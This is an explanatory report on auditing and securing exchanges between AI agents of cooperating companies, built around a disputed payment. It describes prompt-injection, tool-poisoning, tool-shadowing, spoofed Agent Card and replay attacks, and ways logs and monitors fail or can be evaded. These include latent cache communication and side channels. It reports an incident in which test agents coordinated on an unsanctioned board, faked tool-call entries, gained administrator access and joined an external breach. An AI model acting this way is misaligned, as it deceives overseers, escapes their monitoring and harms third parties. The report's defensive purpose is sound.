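PeerReview guarantees detection of a fault only when an honest party has observed its effects. If A and B agree to falsify the order, they can sign a new version, create matching receipts and delete the originals, and every check between them will pass. An operator that runs both agents can do this alone because it holds both keys, so the second signature adds little proof.

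An outside record can still expose the agents. If A had registered the original order in a witnessed log, the replacement would not match it. The agents also could not alter C's record of the charge or the user's own copy of the request. But if they agree on something outside the protocol, there may be no receipt.

When someone asked about collusion at the presentation of *PeerReview* (2007), the presenter answered that the system assigned witnesses by a calculation called consistent hashing, so a computer could not choose its own. This helps in a large network, but three companies have almost no candidates to choose from, so they would need an outside witness.

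Receipts can also fail when only one side is dishonest, because B can read the order, act on it and never send a receipt. A should treat an order without a receipt as unconfirmed, and C could refuse any payment unless B presents an order signed by both A and B. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, similarly moves a purchase to escrow, where a third party holds the money, only after both agents have signed the same commitment. But the commitment has a field for the price and none for the quantity, so it could still leave unclear whether €500 covers one part or ten.

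### What the protection costs

The measured delays are small, but each test timed something different.

| Source | What the test timed | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting a tool call and checking it against policy | 8.3 ms |
| Dai and colleagues | Passing a call through the logging software | 1.2 ms |
| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event in a hash chain | 0.02 ms |

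The 8.3 ms is the median over 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, a program that checks each call before it runs, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 ms. These times include extracting the text, an HTTP round trip, scanning for risks and applying the policy. Aegis also signs and chains its records, but Nian and colleagues give no separate time for this. The test did not measure exchanging receipts with another company, registration in an outside log or waiting for human approval. It mostly shows that checking calls is fast, and provides less evidence about how much delay protecting records across companies would add.

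A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice an extra 8.3 ms. False alarms could matter more. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If B had the same rate on 10,000 valid payments a day, it would hold up 120 of them. The test calls were database queries, file reads and similar jobs, so the rate for payments could be quite different.

The hash chain in *AuditWeave* took only 0.02 ms, though this was 93 times as long as adding entries to an ordinary list in memory. The extra storage is more noticeable. In the Hearsay study, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but 2.78 times as much in practice, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

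Anchoring doesn't have to delay a purchase, because software can send the hashes in the background, as *Agent Flight Recorder* does. For A, B and C, signed receipts for each message and a daily anchor with an outside service would probably be enough. If two of them have the same owner, they should register each order with an outside log before C takes the payment.

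## Securing the channel while keeping it open to inspection

Receipts and outside logs protect the record of an order, but they don't stop a stranger from sending B a false order, or a dishonest supplier from influencing what B's agent does with a real one. To prevent both, the companies have to secure the channel. Encryption is one of the main ways to do so, but it can also hide messages from the systems that monitor the agents.

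### Does a common protocol cost security?

An attacker has to learn how a private connection between A and B works before attacking it. But if B uses A2A, its Agent Card publicly shows where to find the agent and how to log in. B's agent also receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it might follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's product description as readily as one from A. When many companies use the same protocol, a flaw in it can affect them all.

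*A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, argues that opaque execution and a permissive security model together give attackers a potentially large target. According to *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), the analysis found 11 vulnerabilities that are fully compliant with the specification, so a company could pass every compliance test and still have them.

Supporters of shared standards can answer that A and B need to exchange orders anyway. Without A2A they would use email, or an interface that one of them wrote and few people would review. Outsiders were able to find 11 vulnerabilities in A2A because its specification is public, and a fix can reach every company that updates.

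*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to AI agents. Two attacks that exploited the way pages register their tools succeeded every time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one succeeded 94% of the time and the other 100%. Newer models did little to protect users from this flaw in the protocol, but changing the registration rules might protect users of all models.

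Shared defences can be slow or incomplete. A2A's JavaScript kit took four months to support version 1.0, and a security fix could take as long. Published security frameworks also have gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 of them against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They expected an average of at least 2 on a three-point scale for data leakage, but the frameworks averaged 1.34. The scores are only a rough guide because the threat list was drafted with generative AI.

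Few companies seem to be exposed so far. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public Agent Cards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on industry consultations, had found no organisation by mid-2026 that deliberately connected agents across business functions through explicit protocols.

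None of these studies compares attacks on companies with and without a common protocol, so they can't settle the argument. The risk depends largely on how a company uses the protocol. B adds little risk by using A2A with A, because it needs a connection to A anyway, but it adds far more if it accepts orders from any agent that finds its card.

### False Agent Cards

An attacker can register a web address that resembles B's and publish an Agent Card there in B's name. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) recommends signed cards as a defence, but A2A makes signatures optional. A signature also helps A only if A can verify that the signing key belongs to B.

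Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a card with a genuine signature can still be misleading. A real company could sign a card that claims "94.7% accuracy" without evidence, or one that contains hidden instructions for A's assistant.

They built a program called SecCard that checks a card before an agent contacts the provider. It compares the card with the A2A specification, searches for suspicious wording with fixed rules, and then asks a language model whether the card is trying to mislead. They tested it in two ways:

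- They inserted attacks into real cards and made harmless changes to others, for 660 cards in total. With the best model, SecCard caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless cards.
- They wrote 260 synthetic cards that covered ten kinds of attack. Across nine models, the share of attacks caught ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%.

Even with the best result, many alarms would be false if malicious cards were rare. If 10 of 1,000 cards were malicious, SecCard would flag nearly all 10 and about 17 harmless ones. The tests measured detection, so they don't show how often a bad card would fool a purchasing agent. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives a success rate of up to 70% for spoofing in discovery, but the figure is second-hand and concerns peer-to-peer systems.

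For a known partner, A can avoid the problem by storing B's address and public key when the two companies sign their contract. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) calls setup the most security-critical phase, because all later exchanges rely on the identities established then. A should also keep a copy of any card it acts on, since B can replace the one on its website.

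### Malicious tool descriptions

A model reads the descriptions of its tools before choosing one. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) defines tool poisoning as an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description, parameters or prompts.

*MCPTox* (2025) tested such attacks with tools from more than 45 real MCP servers. They succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across models and settings. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* tested newer ones, with mixed results. Of five attacks that relied on a tool's wording, three succeeded less often against the newer models than against the older ones, one stayed at 36%, and one never worked on either group. One of the three that declined still succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 38% against Claude Opus 4.6.

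Safety instructions in the prompt seem to do very little to prevent attacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports on MCP-SafetyBench, a set of 245 tasks that researchers ran on 13 models. The instructions reduced the success of attacks by 1.22%, a difference small enough to be chance.

A malicious tool can do damage even if the agent never calls it. Suppose B's agent has access to C's payment tool and to a free currency converter from an unknown developer. The converter's description could cause the model to enter a different payee whenever it pays through C. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested this kind of attack, called tool shadowing, on three AI coding programs, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. The attack succeeded in most settings.

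Tool shadowing leaves a confusing audit trail. B's log would show an ordinary call to C with the wrong payee, and no call to the converter. To find the cause, an auditor needs to know which tool descriptions were in the model's prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording a hash of the tool descriptions each time the software assembles a prompt. B should also keep the text of the descriptions, and block any tool whose description has changed since someone approved it.

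### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

*Agentic AI Security* (2025) uses the term transitive prompt injection for harmful text that spreads through connected agents. For example, B's agent might read a hidden instruction on a supplier's page and copy it into a reply to A's assistant, which then obeys it. B's signature on the reply would be valid, because B's agent did send it.

An attacker can use another agent's authority without breaking the protocol or gaining any extra permissions. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* cites work in which an outside agent did this, inducing a company's internal tool to perform sensitive operations just by sending it persuasive text.

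In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on such risks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an imaginary company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because a trusted agent performed every action, so the logs look legitimate.

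Limits outside the model, such as the signed grants described earlier, can stop the payment. To trace the instruction, an auditor also needs to know where each piece of text came from. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the software labels text with its source and trust level, and keeps these labels when the agent summarises or stores the text. If B's agent merges A's order and a supplier's page into one summary, the supplier's words could later be mistaken for A's, so the software should mark the whole summary as untrusted or summarise the two separately.

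### Altered and replayed messages

HTTPS prevents an outsider on the network from changing A's order unnoticed, but a server that decrypts the order and passes it on can still change it. Signatures protect against this, as the experiment with signed task lists showed.

A signature does not prevent replay, in which an attacker sends a copy of an old message. If someone resends A's signed order the next day, the signature is still valid and B might buy another ten parts. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking each message for freshness as well as integrity. A can include an expiry time in the signed order, and B can refuse any message whose ID matches one it has already processed.

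Status updates need the same protection. An attacker could stop A from asking why the parts haven't arrived by sending it a false notification that the purchase is complete. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* recommends that agents authenticate the notification channel and sign each update.

The joint guidance also recommends mutual TLS, in which both programs prove their identity with certificates when they connect, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS alone cannot ensure this, because the two programs then protect their messages with keys they both hold. Program B could invent a message from program A, and an auditor could not tell which of them had written it. A therefore needs to sign the order itself.

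### Attacks on the log

An attacker can also target the audit trail. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes three ways: planting text that gives a false source, flooding the log with events, and getting the software to skip a record. It cites a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The line worked because the check relied on the origin stated in a tool's own output. Matching each result to a call the software had made fixed this. Flooding and unlogged routes remain open problems.

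Planted text can also mislead an auditor who uses a language model to search logs. For example, a supplier's message in B's records might contain an instruction to report that everything is in order. One of the ten attacks on Agent Cards similarly targets the model that checks the card. The auditor should therefore use ordinary software to check amounts and signatures, and treat the model's answers as leads to follow up.

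The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents should have no write access to their own logs and that a person should review any request to delete a log. In one of its hypothetical examples, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the employee isn't in the privileged IT group.

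### The 617 findings in six projects

Nian and colleagues used their program Agent Audit, which examines code without running it, to look for security weaknesses in six prominent open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. Agent Audit reported 617 findings and rated 269 (44%) as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let a malicious instruction cause damage.

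These are warnings from a scanner, and only 134 were in its highest confidence tier. Some may be about intended behavior, since OpenHands and SWE-agent are built to run code that a model writes. Nian and colleagues call the total a lower bound, but that holds only if the findings are genuine. Their study examined no commercial products.

The scan did not measure auditability either. Nian and colleagues argue that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a program can have a serious flaw and still keep a good log of the attack. The number is also little help in judging the drawbacks of a common protocol, because most of the weaknesses concern how each project handles its own tools.

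### What encryption hides from a gateway

When A's order passes through a gateway, the first HTTPS connection ends there. The gateway decrypts the order, can read or change it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. An eavesdropper on either connection cannot read the order, but the gateway's operator can.

With end-to-end encryption, A's software encrypts the payload so that only B can decrypt it. The gateway can still record the message's size, its time, and anything A leaves readable in the headers, such as the name of a tool. It can't check whether the order is for €500 or €5,000, or scan the text for malicious instructions. If the order only needs protection against changes, a signature is enough and leaves it readable.

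The joint guidance recommends both encryption and unified audit logs of all interactions between agents, but it does not explain how three companies could combine them. The companies have four main options.

| Option | Who can read the content | Who can falsify the record | What a breach exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection at a gateway | A, B and the gateway's operator | The operator, unless the agents sign their messages | Messages that pass during the breach, and any stored ones |
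| Logging at the endpoints | A and B | Each company, in its own log | One company's log |
| Records encrypted to an auditor | The auditor, and the company that wrote them | The company that wrote them | From the store, only sizes and times. With the auditor's key as well, every record encrypted to it |
| Selected fields with proof | The auditor, for the disclosed fields only | The company, until it signs the record | From the auditor, the disclosed fields. From the company, the full record |

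#### Inspection at a gateway

A gateway can stop a payment before it happens, and it keeps a record that the agent cannot edit. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which checks tool calls from a similar position, blocked all 48 prepared attacks in tests. Its developers chose the attacks, so an attacker who had studied Aegis might still succeed.

A gateway is a valuable target for attackers because it collects readable messages from many agents, and often their login tokens too. Companies can reduce the damage from a breach by storing only the fields they check. Each company can also run its own gateway. If A, B and C shared one, its operator could read all of B's orders and work out B's prices and customers.

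#### Logging at the endpoints

Here each company records a message just before encrypting it or just after decrypting it. This reveals nothing new to outsiders, since A and B could both already read the order.

But an agent's own software may leave entries out, as SWE-agent did in the Hearsay study. A separate program on A's side can write the log instead. It can also block the order if it exceeds the user's limit, which makes the program a small gateway inside A. This resolves much of the conflict between encryption and inspection, because A can inspect the order before encrypting it. An outside auditor still depends on A to hand over the log.

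#### Records encrypted to a named auditor

The companies can choose an auditor in advance and encrypt their records so that the auditor can open them without further help. For each record, B's software would:

1. Sign the record with B's private key.
2. Encrypt the signed record with a new random key.
3. Encrypt that random key with the auditor's public key, and store both results.

Without the signature, an outsider could use the auditor's public key to create a record that appeared to come from B. The storage provider can delete records but can't read them. B can't easily withhold the records later if it stores them with A or another outside party.

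Nobody else can check what B has encrypted, so B could store meaningless data for months without anyone noticing. The auditor should therefore open a random sample. If a share $f$ of the records is unreadable, a sample of $n$ records finds at least one of them with a probability of about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the records were unreadable, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling would not expose a false but plausible record. To detect one, the auditor needs A's or C's copy.

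The auditor's private key is the weak point. A thief who has the key and the records can read years of orders, and if the auditor loses the key, nobody can open the encrypted copies. If the auditor uses a new key each month and stores the old keys separately, a stolen key exposes only one month's records. The auditor can also split each key so that two people have to cooperate to use it.

#### Selected fields with proof

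A company may want to prove one fact from a record without revealing the rest. When B creates the record, it computes a separate hash for each field:

$$d_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{salt}_i, \text{name}_i, \text{value}_i)$$

The salt is a long random value that prevents guessing, as with the hashes of erased text. B signs the list of hashes and gives it to A with the order confirmation. To reveal the charge later, B gives the auditor that field's salt, name and value. The auditor recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list. SD-JWT, an IETF format for digital credentials, works this way.

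B can't change a field after signing, but it can refuse to disclose one that makes it look bad. The contract should therefore list the fields that each company must reveal in a dispute. The method also suits typed fields better than free text, because B has to disclose a whole sentence or none of it. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a more advanced technique, could show that a charge was within a limit without revealing either number. This would be unnecessary for the disputed order, because the auditor needs to see both amounts anyway.

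### The four options in the disputed order

Suppose A has stored the user's total limit of €500, and A's order has separate fields for quantity and price.

| Option | Before the payment | During the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at A's gateway | The gateway multiplies €500 by ten, compares the result with the limit and blocks the order | A has a record of the blocked order |
| Logging at the endpoints | Nothing stops the order unless the logging program also checks it | B's log shows "each". A's log shows "in total", if A hands it over |
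| Records encrypted to an auditor | Nothing stops the order | The auditor opens both companies' records and finds the difference |
| Selected fields with proof | Nothing stops the order | A proves the limit and C proves the charge. B's supplier and the user's card number stay hidden |

A check protects the user's money only if it runs before the payment and in the right place. B's gateway would have approved the order because A's message did not include the total.

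A might compromise by leaving the quantity and the limit readable for a gateway and encrypting everything else. However, the readable field could contain "€500 in total" and the encrypted text "€500 each", in which case the gateway would approve the order and B's agent might follow the encrypted text. B should take limits only from the readable fields, and A's signature should cover both parts so that nobody can combine the fields of one order with the text of another.

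### How to choose

A sensible rule is to let a program read a field only if it must act on that field before the purchase goes ahead. The companies can keep the rest encrypted until a dispute arises. How strictly to apply the rule depends on how sensitive the data is and how far the companies trust each other.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three kinds of link between agents. An organisation can fully control its internal links, and a contract can govern links between organisations, but links to the open web may have no governance. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, advises companies to agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation before their agents interact. When an agent connects to an anonymous party, the company should assume that someone might attack or manipulate the agent.

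| Who runs the other agent | Ordinary data, such as part numbers | Sensitive data, such as health or card details |
|---|---|---|
| The same company | Inspect and log full messages at a gateway | Check only the necessary fields at the gateway, and encrypt full records to an internal auditor |
| A partner under contract | Each company runs its own gateway, keeps its own log and shares records on request | Check before encrypting end to end, encrypt records to an auditor both companies accept, and disclose selected fields where they are enough |
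| A stranger | Inspect everything that arrives, and give the agent no access to payments | Don't send it |

A, B and C are partners, and most of their data is ordinary. A should check the order against the user's limit before sending it, and B and C should check it again if they have the user's signed grant. Each company can keep its own readable log. The user's conversation with A's assistant may contain private details, so A should encrypt the full conversation to an auditor whom B and C also accept. The card details should go only to C.

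The joint guidance would be stricter, since it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An order for ten parts totalling €500 might qualify, but a €5,000 payment probably would not. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

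## Checking for communication outside the protocol

Signatures, gateways and approval rules protect only the messages that agents send through the protocol. Suppose A's assistant and B's agent can both edit a shared spreadsheet of part specifications. If A's assistant leaves a comment there that the customer will pay up to €5,000, B's agent may act on it, and the A2A log will still show a complete and correctly signed exchange.

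Let $M$ be everything the agents communicated about a piece of work, $P$ the part they sent through the protocol, and $L$ the part that the log holds. If the log contains no forged entries, then

$$L \subseteq P \subseteq M$$

Receipts and sequence numbers can show that $L$ equals $P$, but not that $P$ equals $M$, because the log is the same with or without the comment in the spreadsheet. Any route outside the recorded protocol is a side channel. A company that calls its audit trail complete needs evidence from outside the log that its agents used no side channels.

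### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to isolate them from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. The board was inside an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software packages. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

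OpenAI's agents also have an official tool for working together, according to the company's technical report on the incident. A complete log of that tool would have contained none of the 70,000 messages.

The investigators relied mainly on two records. One was a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, from which they identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages between agents. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. These showed which agent wrote or read a message and what it did next, so the investigators could follow a request from one agent to another agent's action.

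An independent record connected the two companies' cases. According to OpenAI, nothing pointed to a link as of 19 July. The next day, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

Several things were missing or doubtful.

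| Gap | What the investigators knew about it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from before 6 July | OpenAI replaced the package service that day, which erased the earlier board | METR could not trace how the exchange began |
| Messages sent elsewhere | OpenAI estimates that the copy holds at least 95% of those sent through the package service. Agents also shared files through outside services | Some exchanges may have left no record |
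| Parts of transcripts | METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board | Some messages have no known author |
| Times of single actions | Transcripts gave only approximate start and end times | METR estimated the rest, and checked its method against 20 exact times |
| False entries | About 7% of transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked | METR found only small, obvious cases, and could not exclude subtler ones |

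The erased messages may still exist, since OpenAI reports that it preserved the old service's storage on 5 July. But METR saw only one transcript and no copy of the board from before the replacement. OpenAI copied the surviving board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out.

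The two reports also differ in emphasis on the faked entries. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with METR's 7% only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR read, or if OpenAI and METR counted different things.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Any operator can copy this test. But even if an investigator traces all 100 messages, unknown agents could still have written about 3% of the total, because a sample of that size would miss them with probability $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. More importantly, a sample from one board cannot reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Most of the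 transcripts came from a search for agents that had used this board, so those agents would probably be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of failure to act as a main finding of OpenAI's report. The responders had a record of a side channel but did not treat it as an incident in itself. OpenAI now plans to escalate cases where agents coordinate without authorisation.

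### Messages made of numbers

The agents in July at least wrote in words, but other systems let models exchange their internal numerical states directly, which researchers call latent communication. When a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and keeps some of them in a store called the KV cache. The cache normally stays inside the model and saves it from processing the whole text again for every token it writes.

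Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, passed it from one model to another. Both models read the same question and build their own caches. A small trained network then translates the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds the result to the receiver's cache, layer by layer:

$$C_n^{\text{new}} = C_n + F_n(C_n, S_n)$$

Here $C_n$ is the receiver's cache at layer $n$, $S_n$ is the sender's cache at the matching layer, and $F_n$ is the trained network. The receiver generates its answer from the combined cache, and the sender produces no text.

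On four sets of multiple-choice questions, exchanging caches was about 3.1 to 5.4% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast on average. In one timing test with two very small models, the cache exchange took 445 milliseconds and the text exchange took 1,596, of which the sender spent 1,312 writing its message. *Cache-to-Cache* contrasts cache exchange with MCP and A2A, which both rely on text.

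Later systems vary the method. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), agents pass on the states from a model's last layer instead of its cache. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents LatentMAS. Compared with agents that wrote to one another, it ran 2.6 to 7 times as fast and used 59.4 to 87.9% fewer tokens. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of the same model can usually share caches directly, while different models need a learned translation.

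The accuracy gains do not prove that the receiver got information about the question from the sender. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. On medical questions, a blank cache lowered LatentMAS's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from receiving some cache, whichever question it came from. However, when the receiver needed facts that only the sender had seen, a mid-sized model answered every question correctly with the right cache, compared with about a quarter when the cache held irrelevant facts. The same kind of test detected no transfer of specific content through the translation network that Cache-to-Cache's developers had released.

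### What an auditor can learn from a stored cache

A stored cache contains millions of unlabeled numbers, but software can sometimes recover the text that the model had read. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrated this for ordinary caches, and *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) recovered all the tokens from deliberately scrambled caches. If A's assistant had sent its cache to B's agent, an auditor might recover the user's words "€500 in total", but that would show only what A's assistant had read. B could recover them too, along with anything private in the same conversation.

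*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) distinguishes the information a message contains from the information the receiver uses. A's cache could contain the correct limit while B's agent acted as if the limit were €500 each. An auditor could check whether the agent used the cache by adapting the swap test and rerunning B's agent with the cache from a different order. If the agent still buys ten parts at €500 each, the cache's contents probably did not determine the purchase. The auditor would need both caches, the exact model, and enough runs to separate the effect from chance.

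Other tools are meant to put internal states into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such method, and another uses an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about a second model's states. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked four oracles to name a secret word that a model had learned but never wrote. The oracles were right 17 to 65% of the time, and their stated confidence was useless as a guide. They did better when choosing from a list of 20 possible words, so "each or in total?" would be a better question for the disputed order than "what was the limit?" Even then, a negative answer proves little, because a concept can be present in the states without the oracle reporting it (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

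### Require text, store the states or forbid the method

An operator could require the sender to write a text version of every message. If the sender writes it first, the exchange loses most of the time saved by using numbers. If the sender writes it afterwards, the exchange stays fast, but the text may not match what the receiver took from the numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a compromise in which agents use text wherever people need to supervise them and internal states for the steps in between. Designers would still have to decide which steps need supervision, and in the disputed order, the mistake happened at a handoff that a designer might have classed as an intermediate step.

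Storing the states keeps the evidence for better tools in the future, but it takes a lot of space. The cache of Qwen3-8B, an open model, needs about 147 KB per token at the usual precision, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.5 GB. If B handled 10,000 such orders a day, it would have to store about 15 TB. It would also have to keep every version of the models and translation networks, because the stored states can't be interpreted without them. And since others can recover text from a cache, B would have to protect the store as carefully as the conversations themselves.

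Forbidding the method is the best choice for payments and for any exchange between companies. A, B and C would lose very little. Their agents exchange a few short messages per order, so saving a second on each hardly matters, and companies that rent their models usually can't access the caches anyway. Inside one company, where thousands of agents may work on the same problem, the method saves more time and a ban is harder to defend. There, the operator could allow shared caches for research and drafting, but require a typed message before any agent spends money or changes a record.

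A ban does not remove the problem entirely, because ordinary-looking text can also carry a hidden meaning that only the receiving agent recognises.

### Comparing network traffic with the protocol log

A firewall or similar device can record the time, destination and size of every connection that an agent's machine makes. The operator can then check each connection against the protocol log. If B's agent contacts an unknown server just before it chooses a supplier, and the log has no message from that time, the operator should find out why. This comparison is reliable only if the agent has no control over the traffic record.

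This check fails when agents use a permitted connection for another purpose. The July board was inside a service that the agents were supposed to contact, so a list of destinations would have looked normal at first. Traffic volume was a better clue, because on 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that the service stopped working. A few short notes would not have stood out. The check also misses data that agents on the same machine exchange through its memory, and it shows only the size and timing of encrypted traffic. When agents belong to different companies, each company sees only its own traffic, so company A cannot tell whether company B's agent also contacted a supplier that A had ruled out.

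### An inventory of shared files and memory

Two agents can communicate wherever one can write and the other can read. An operator can list these places, which may include folders, databases, software caches, calendars, support tickets and the agents' long-term memory, then remove any access the agents don't need and log every write to the places they can still reach. The list should cover file names and comments as well as file contents, because agents can put messages there too.

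Each agent also needs its own credential. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs shared a single credential for the package service, so an auditor could not have used a log of account names to tell apart the agents that wrote on the earlier board.

To test the inventory, the operator can put a made-up reference number in one agent's private files and search the other agents' records for it. If the number turns up but no recorded message carried it, the inventory is missing a route. The test catches only copied text, so it would miss an agent that paraphrased the file. An inventory also misses notes deleted by an agent before the next inspection and outside services that nobody knew the agents could reach.

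### Coordination that no recorded message explains

The third check looks at what the agents did. Suppose three suppliers' agents all offer B the same part at €499.37, and the logs contain no record of contact between them. They may have agreed on the price through a side channel, but they may also run on the same model and have read the same price list. To judge which is more likely, B needs to know how often agents would agree without communicating. If copies of a model each choose a certain supplier 80% of the time when working alone, two of them will both choose it 64% of the time.

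Side channels are also easier to use when the agents run on similar models. METR often saw agents respond correctly to messages that seemed to contain too little context, possibly because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. A person who found such a message might not recognise it as a message.

What an agent knows is better evidence of communication outside the protocol than whether it agrees with another agent. If B's agent quotes a reference number that exists only in A's private files, and no recorded message contains it, the number must have reached B's agent some other way. This evidence is weaker if the agent could have found the information elsewhere. In July, one agent posted login credentials to the board for others to use, but it had found them in a public dataset, where another agent could have found them too.

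An operator can also search its own agents' written reasoning for signs of contact with other agents. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of this kind would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made this estimate itself and in hindsight. The method depends on agents writing down what they are doing, and A cannot apply it to B's agent because A2A keeps that agent's reasoning private.

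All of these methods can miss a side channel that carries little data and has small effects. For A, B and C, the inventory is the best place to start, because agents from different companies should share very few places. Deleting the shared spreadsheet, or making it read-only for both agents, would take a few minutes and close the route used in the opening example.

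## Reconstructing a failure and assigning responsibility

Once the companies have closed the shared spreadsheet, an auditor can treat the recorded messages as the main account of what A's assistant told B's agent. After the user complains about the €5,000 charge, the auditor preserves the records, verifies them, joins them, tests the rules, finds the step that caused the failure, and assigns responsibility, in that order. Changing the order is risky because, for example, an auditor who joins records before verifying them can build a convincing history around a forged message.

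How far the auditor gets depends on what the companies kept.

| Company | Bare protocol log | Full audit trail adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its message to B ("up to €500 each") and the task's final state | The user's request, a limit of €500 in total signed by the user, and B's receipt for the order |
| B | A's message, a payment request for €5,000, C's confirmation | A's signature, the check before payment, any retries, and a note that no approval was required |
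| C | The payment request and the charge | B's signature, the order number and the trace identifier |

In the full version, A recorded the user's signed limit but didn't pass it on, so neither B nor C could check the payment against it.

### Preserve the records

On the day of the complaint, all three companies should stop deleting records related to the order. This is urgent if they have only bare logs, because B may lose the finished task at its next restart. It is less urgent with the full trail, since each company already holds signed copies of what the others sent.

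A also needs to preserve the version of its assistant, the prompt, the settings and the tool descriptions. If A rents its model, only the provider can keep the exact version available. According to Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), contracts with AI vendors may not cover cooperation with forensic investigations, so A should negotiate a right to that cooperation in advance.

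The US government published advice on such evidence on 16 October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents involving "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. One practice concerns evidence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should keep these items as far as the investigation requires:

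- model weights, intermediate checkpoints and the environments the agents ran in
- sandbox and network logs
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

They should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs good enough to reconstruct the agents' actions and written reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

The disputed order might fall under this guidance, which lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a "control incident". But the definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits set by the operator. If a supplier's hidden instruction caused the overspending, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the action as instructed. A may therefore have to finish most of its investigation before it knows whether the guidance applies, and should preserve the evidence either way.

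*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism partly applies here, because the user depends on records that A controls. The guidance does ask operators to share timelines and transcripts with affected parties' responders, but a private customer has no response team. A should therefore give the user a signed copy of the limit at the time of the order.

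More detailed guidance may follow. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans work on logging and forensic evidence for AI systems but has set no deadlines.

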